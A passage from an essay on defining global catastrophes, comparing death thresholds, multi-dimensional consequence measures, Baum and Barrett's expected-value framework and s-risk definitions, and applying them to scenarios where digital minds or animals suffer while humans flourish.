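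A number of deaths is also easier to check than a loss of "potential" or "value". Historians can agree that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than 10 million people. But the result can still depend on how deaths are counted. Governments reported about 7 million deaths from Covid-19 in all, which is below the threshold, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, which is above it. People who disagree about whether Covid-19 crossed the threshold can at least trace their disagreement to the choice of statistical method.

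Baum and Barrett raise the more serious objection that the thresholds are arbitrary and don't mark any deeper reason for concern. They think an event matters because of how it changes the long-term course of civilisation, and that the number of deaths is a poor guide to this. Extinction need not be far worse than the death of 99% of people, for instance, because the survivors might never rebuild. A disaster that kills only a few thousand people could also have permanent effects.

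This seems right about the long-term stakes, but the numbers are still useful for some purposes. An emergency planner deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs an estimate of casualties and doesn't need one of the long-term future. Using the planner's estimate to argue about what would be worst for the world is a problem, because it may leave out most of what is at stake.

### Measures that count other things

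Willis and colleagues keep the 10 million threshold but consider it insufficient. They assess each danger by four kinds of consequence:

- *mortality*, in bands that run from millions of deaths or fewer to billions or more, within a few years
- *ecosystem instability*, from slight damage to the destruction of an ecosystem
- *societal instability*, meaning disruption to economies and governments
- *reduced human capability*, meaning losses in things like bodily health, relationships with others and control over one's surroundings

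Besides mortality, each kind has a scale for how far the harm spreads and how long it lasts. The stated reason for going beyond mortality is that an event with relatively few deaths could still bring civil society to a halt. Harm that builds up slowly is also included.

The four categories cover several of the omissions. A billion people in permanent pain would have much less human capability, as would the subjects of a bloodless tyranny, who would have lost control over their surroundings. Mass sterility would presumably count as a loss of bodily health. But the categories add no new beneficiaries. They include ecosystems because humans depend on them, and none of the four scales measures an individual animal's pain.

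Willis and colleagues borrow the idea of capability from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who has also applied it to animals, arguing that they too have lives they should be able to lead. A fifth category for reduced animal capability would therefore fit the framework. The team may have had good reasons to leave it out, since the Act told them to assess threats to human civilization.

Digital minds might be counted on another basis. If people who uploaded their minds are still part of humanity, uploads who lost all control over their surroundings would have lost a human capability, although it is hard to say what bodily health would mean for them. An artificial mind that never resembled any person would have a weaker claim to be counted.

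Baum and Barrett go further and replace the list of consequences with a single quantity. They write the expected value of an action *a* as

EV(a) = Σ P(c) ∫∫ V(c, s, t) ds dt

where P(c) is the probability of a consequence *c*, and V(c, s, t) is the value of that consequence at place *s* and time *t*. The integrals add up value over all of space and time. V is utility multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Baum and Barrett set this factor at 1, so a unit of utility counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs. They suggest that the most precise term for what people should worry about might be "permanent catastrophe", meaning any event that permanently reduces total utility at each moment.

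In Baum and Barrett's equation, utility is whatever ultimately matters about an outcome, which could include a hen's pain or a digital mind's boredom. But their graph of civilisation's possible futures plots only total human utility. The mathematics would work equally well if the graph included other beings' utility, so the theory doesn't require their exclusion.

Baum and Barrett's proposal also sets no minimum size for the harm. Under it, a law that made one person in each generation slightly unhappy for ever would count as a permanent catastrophe, though few people would call it one. They accept that a single death could have lasting effects worth taking seriously, and they don't think the terminology matters much.

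In their diagram, extinction is the worst outcome, with utility at zero. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could make total utility negative, which would be worse, but treat this as beyond the paper's scope.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Althaus and Gloor introduced the term in a 2016 essay for the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. By 2017, the organisation's researchers were using a definition that required far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The Center later redefined an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. A further clarification limits the comparison to suffering that people's actions could affect, so that suffering in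 an unreachable galaxy doesn't make suffering here seem insignificant.

Both versions require only that someone suffers, without naming a species or any other subject, so hens, humans, aliens and digital minds count equally if they are sentient. Bostrom's "hellish" level of severity refers to similar futures.

An s-risk is defined by suffering rather than deaths, so a future in which nobody ever died could be the worst s-risk of all. The painless death of everyone on Earth would far exceed every threshold in the table above but would not be an s-risk, and neither would the replacement of humanity by unfeeling machines.

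S-risks also differ from Baum and Barrett's futures with negative utility, because suffering doesn't have to outweigh happiness in an s-risk. If humans enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness while digital minds endured 100 units of suffering, total utility would be positive, at 900. Whether this future was an s-risk would depend only on whether 100 units was enough suffering to meet the definition. Someone who thinks great happiness can make up for great suffering might not regard every s-risk as a bad future overall.

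The two versions of the definition can disagree because they compare the suffering with different things, and including animals widens the disagreement. The earlier version compares it with past suffering. Animals have existed for more than 500 million years. If 10¹⁸ animals are suffering at any moment, the illustrative figure used in the discussion of Bostrom's definition, the past contains about 5 × 10²⁶ years of animal suffering. Another billion years at the same rate would add 10²⁷ years, which is enormous but only twice the past total, and so not "far greater" than what came before. Anyone who fully counts past animals will therefore find it harder to classify the continued suffering of animals on Earth as an s-risk. Counting only humans in the past but including animals in the future would make the increase look much larger, but it would be inconsistent.

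Under the revised version, significance depends instead on the share of expected future suffering. If the expected total is 100 units and Earth's animals account for 60, their suffering is clearly significant. If there is also a serious chance that digital minds will suffer on a galactic scale, the expected total might be a billion units, and the same 60 would be a tiny share of it, even though the animals would be no better off.

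### Scenarios 3 and 4

The table applies these measures to the two scenarios in which humans flourish while others suffer.

| Measure | Scenario 3: digital minds suffer | Scenario 4: animals suffer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million human deaths or $10 trillion | No | No |
| More than 10% of humanity killed or seriously harmed | No | No |
| The four kinds of consequence | Only if the minds count as human, or their suffering disrupts human society | Only through effects on ecosystems or people |
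| Permanent fall in total utility | Yes, if utility includes digital minds | Yes, if utility includes animals and they would otherwise have been better off |
| S-risk, earlier version | Yes, if the numbers are large enough | Probably not if it stays on Earth |
| S-risk, revised version | Yes, if it is a large share of expected suffering | Yes, if it is a large share of expected suffering |

Neither scenario meets the death thresholds, because no humans die in either. The damage clause doesn't change this, since the economy can thrive while the digital minds suffer, and their suffering may even be profitable. The clause would start to matter if the digital minds went on strike, but an official who looked only at the damage figures might then treat the strike as the catastrophe and overlook the suffering.

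Scenario 3 easily meets the earlier s-risk definition if the minds are numerous. Bostrom thinks one star could run 10²⁵ brain copies. If all of them were suffering, they would match the illustrative figure for all past suffering of Earth's animals in about fifty years, even if a year of an animal's suffering counted as much as a year of theirs. After 50,000 years, their total suffering would be about a thousand times that figure. Scenario 4 could reach a similar scale only if people took the animals to other planets. A thousand planets, each with animal suffering at Earth's level for a billion years, would contain about 2,000 times as much as Earth's past.

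A "permanent fall in total utility" has to be measured from some baseline. In scenario 3 the minds are new, so their suffering pulls the total below what it was before anyone created them. In scenario 4 the animals are already suffering, so there is no fall from today's level if their suffering simply continues. Baum and Barrett, however, insist that the right comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. If people would have ended factory farming within a century, and some event ensures that they never do, that event causes a loss even though nothing on the farms has changed.
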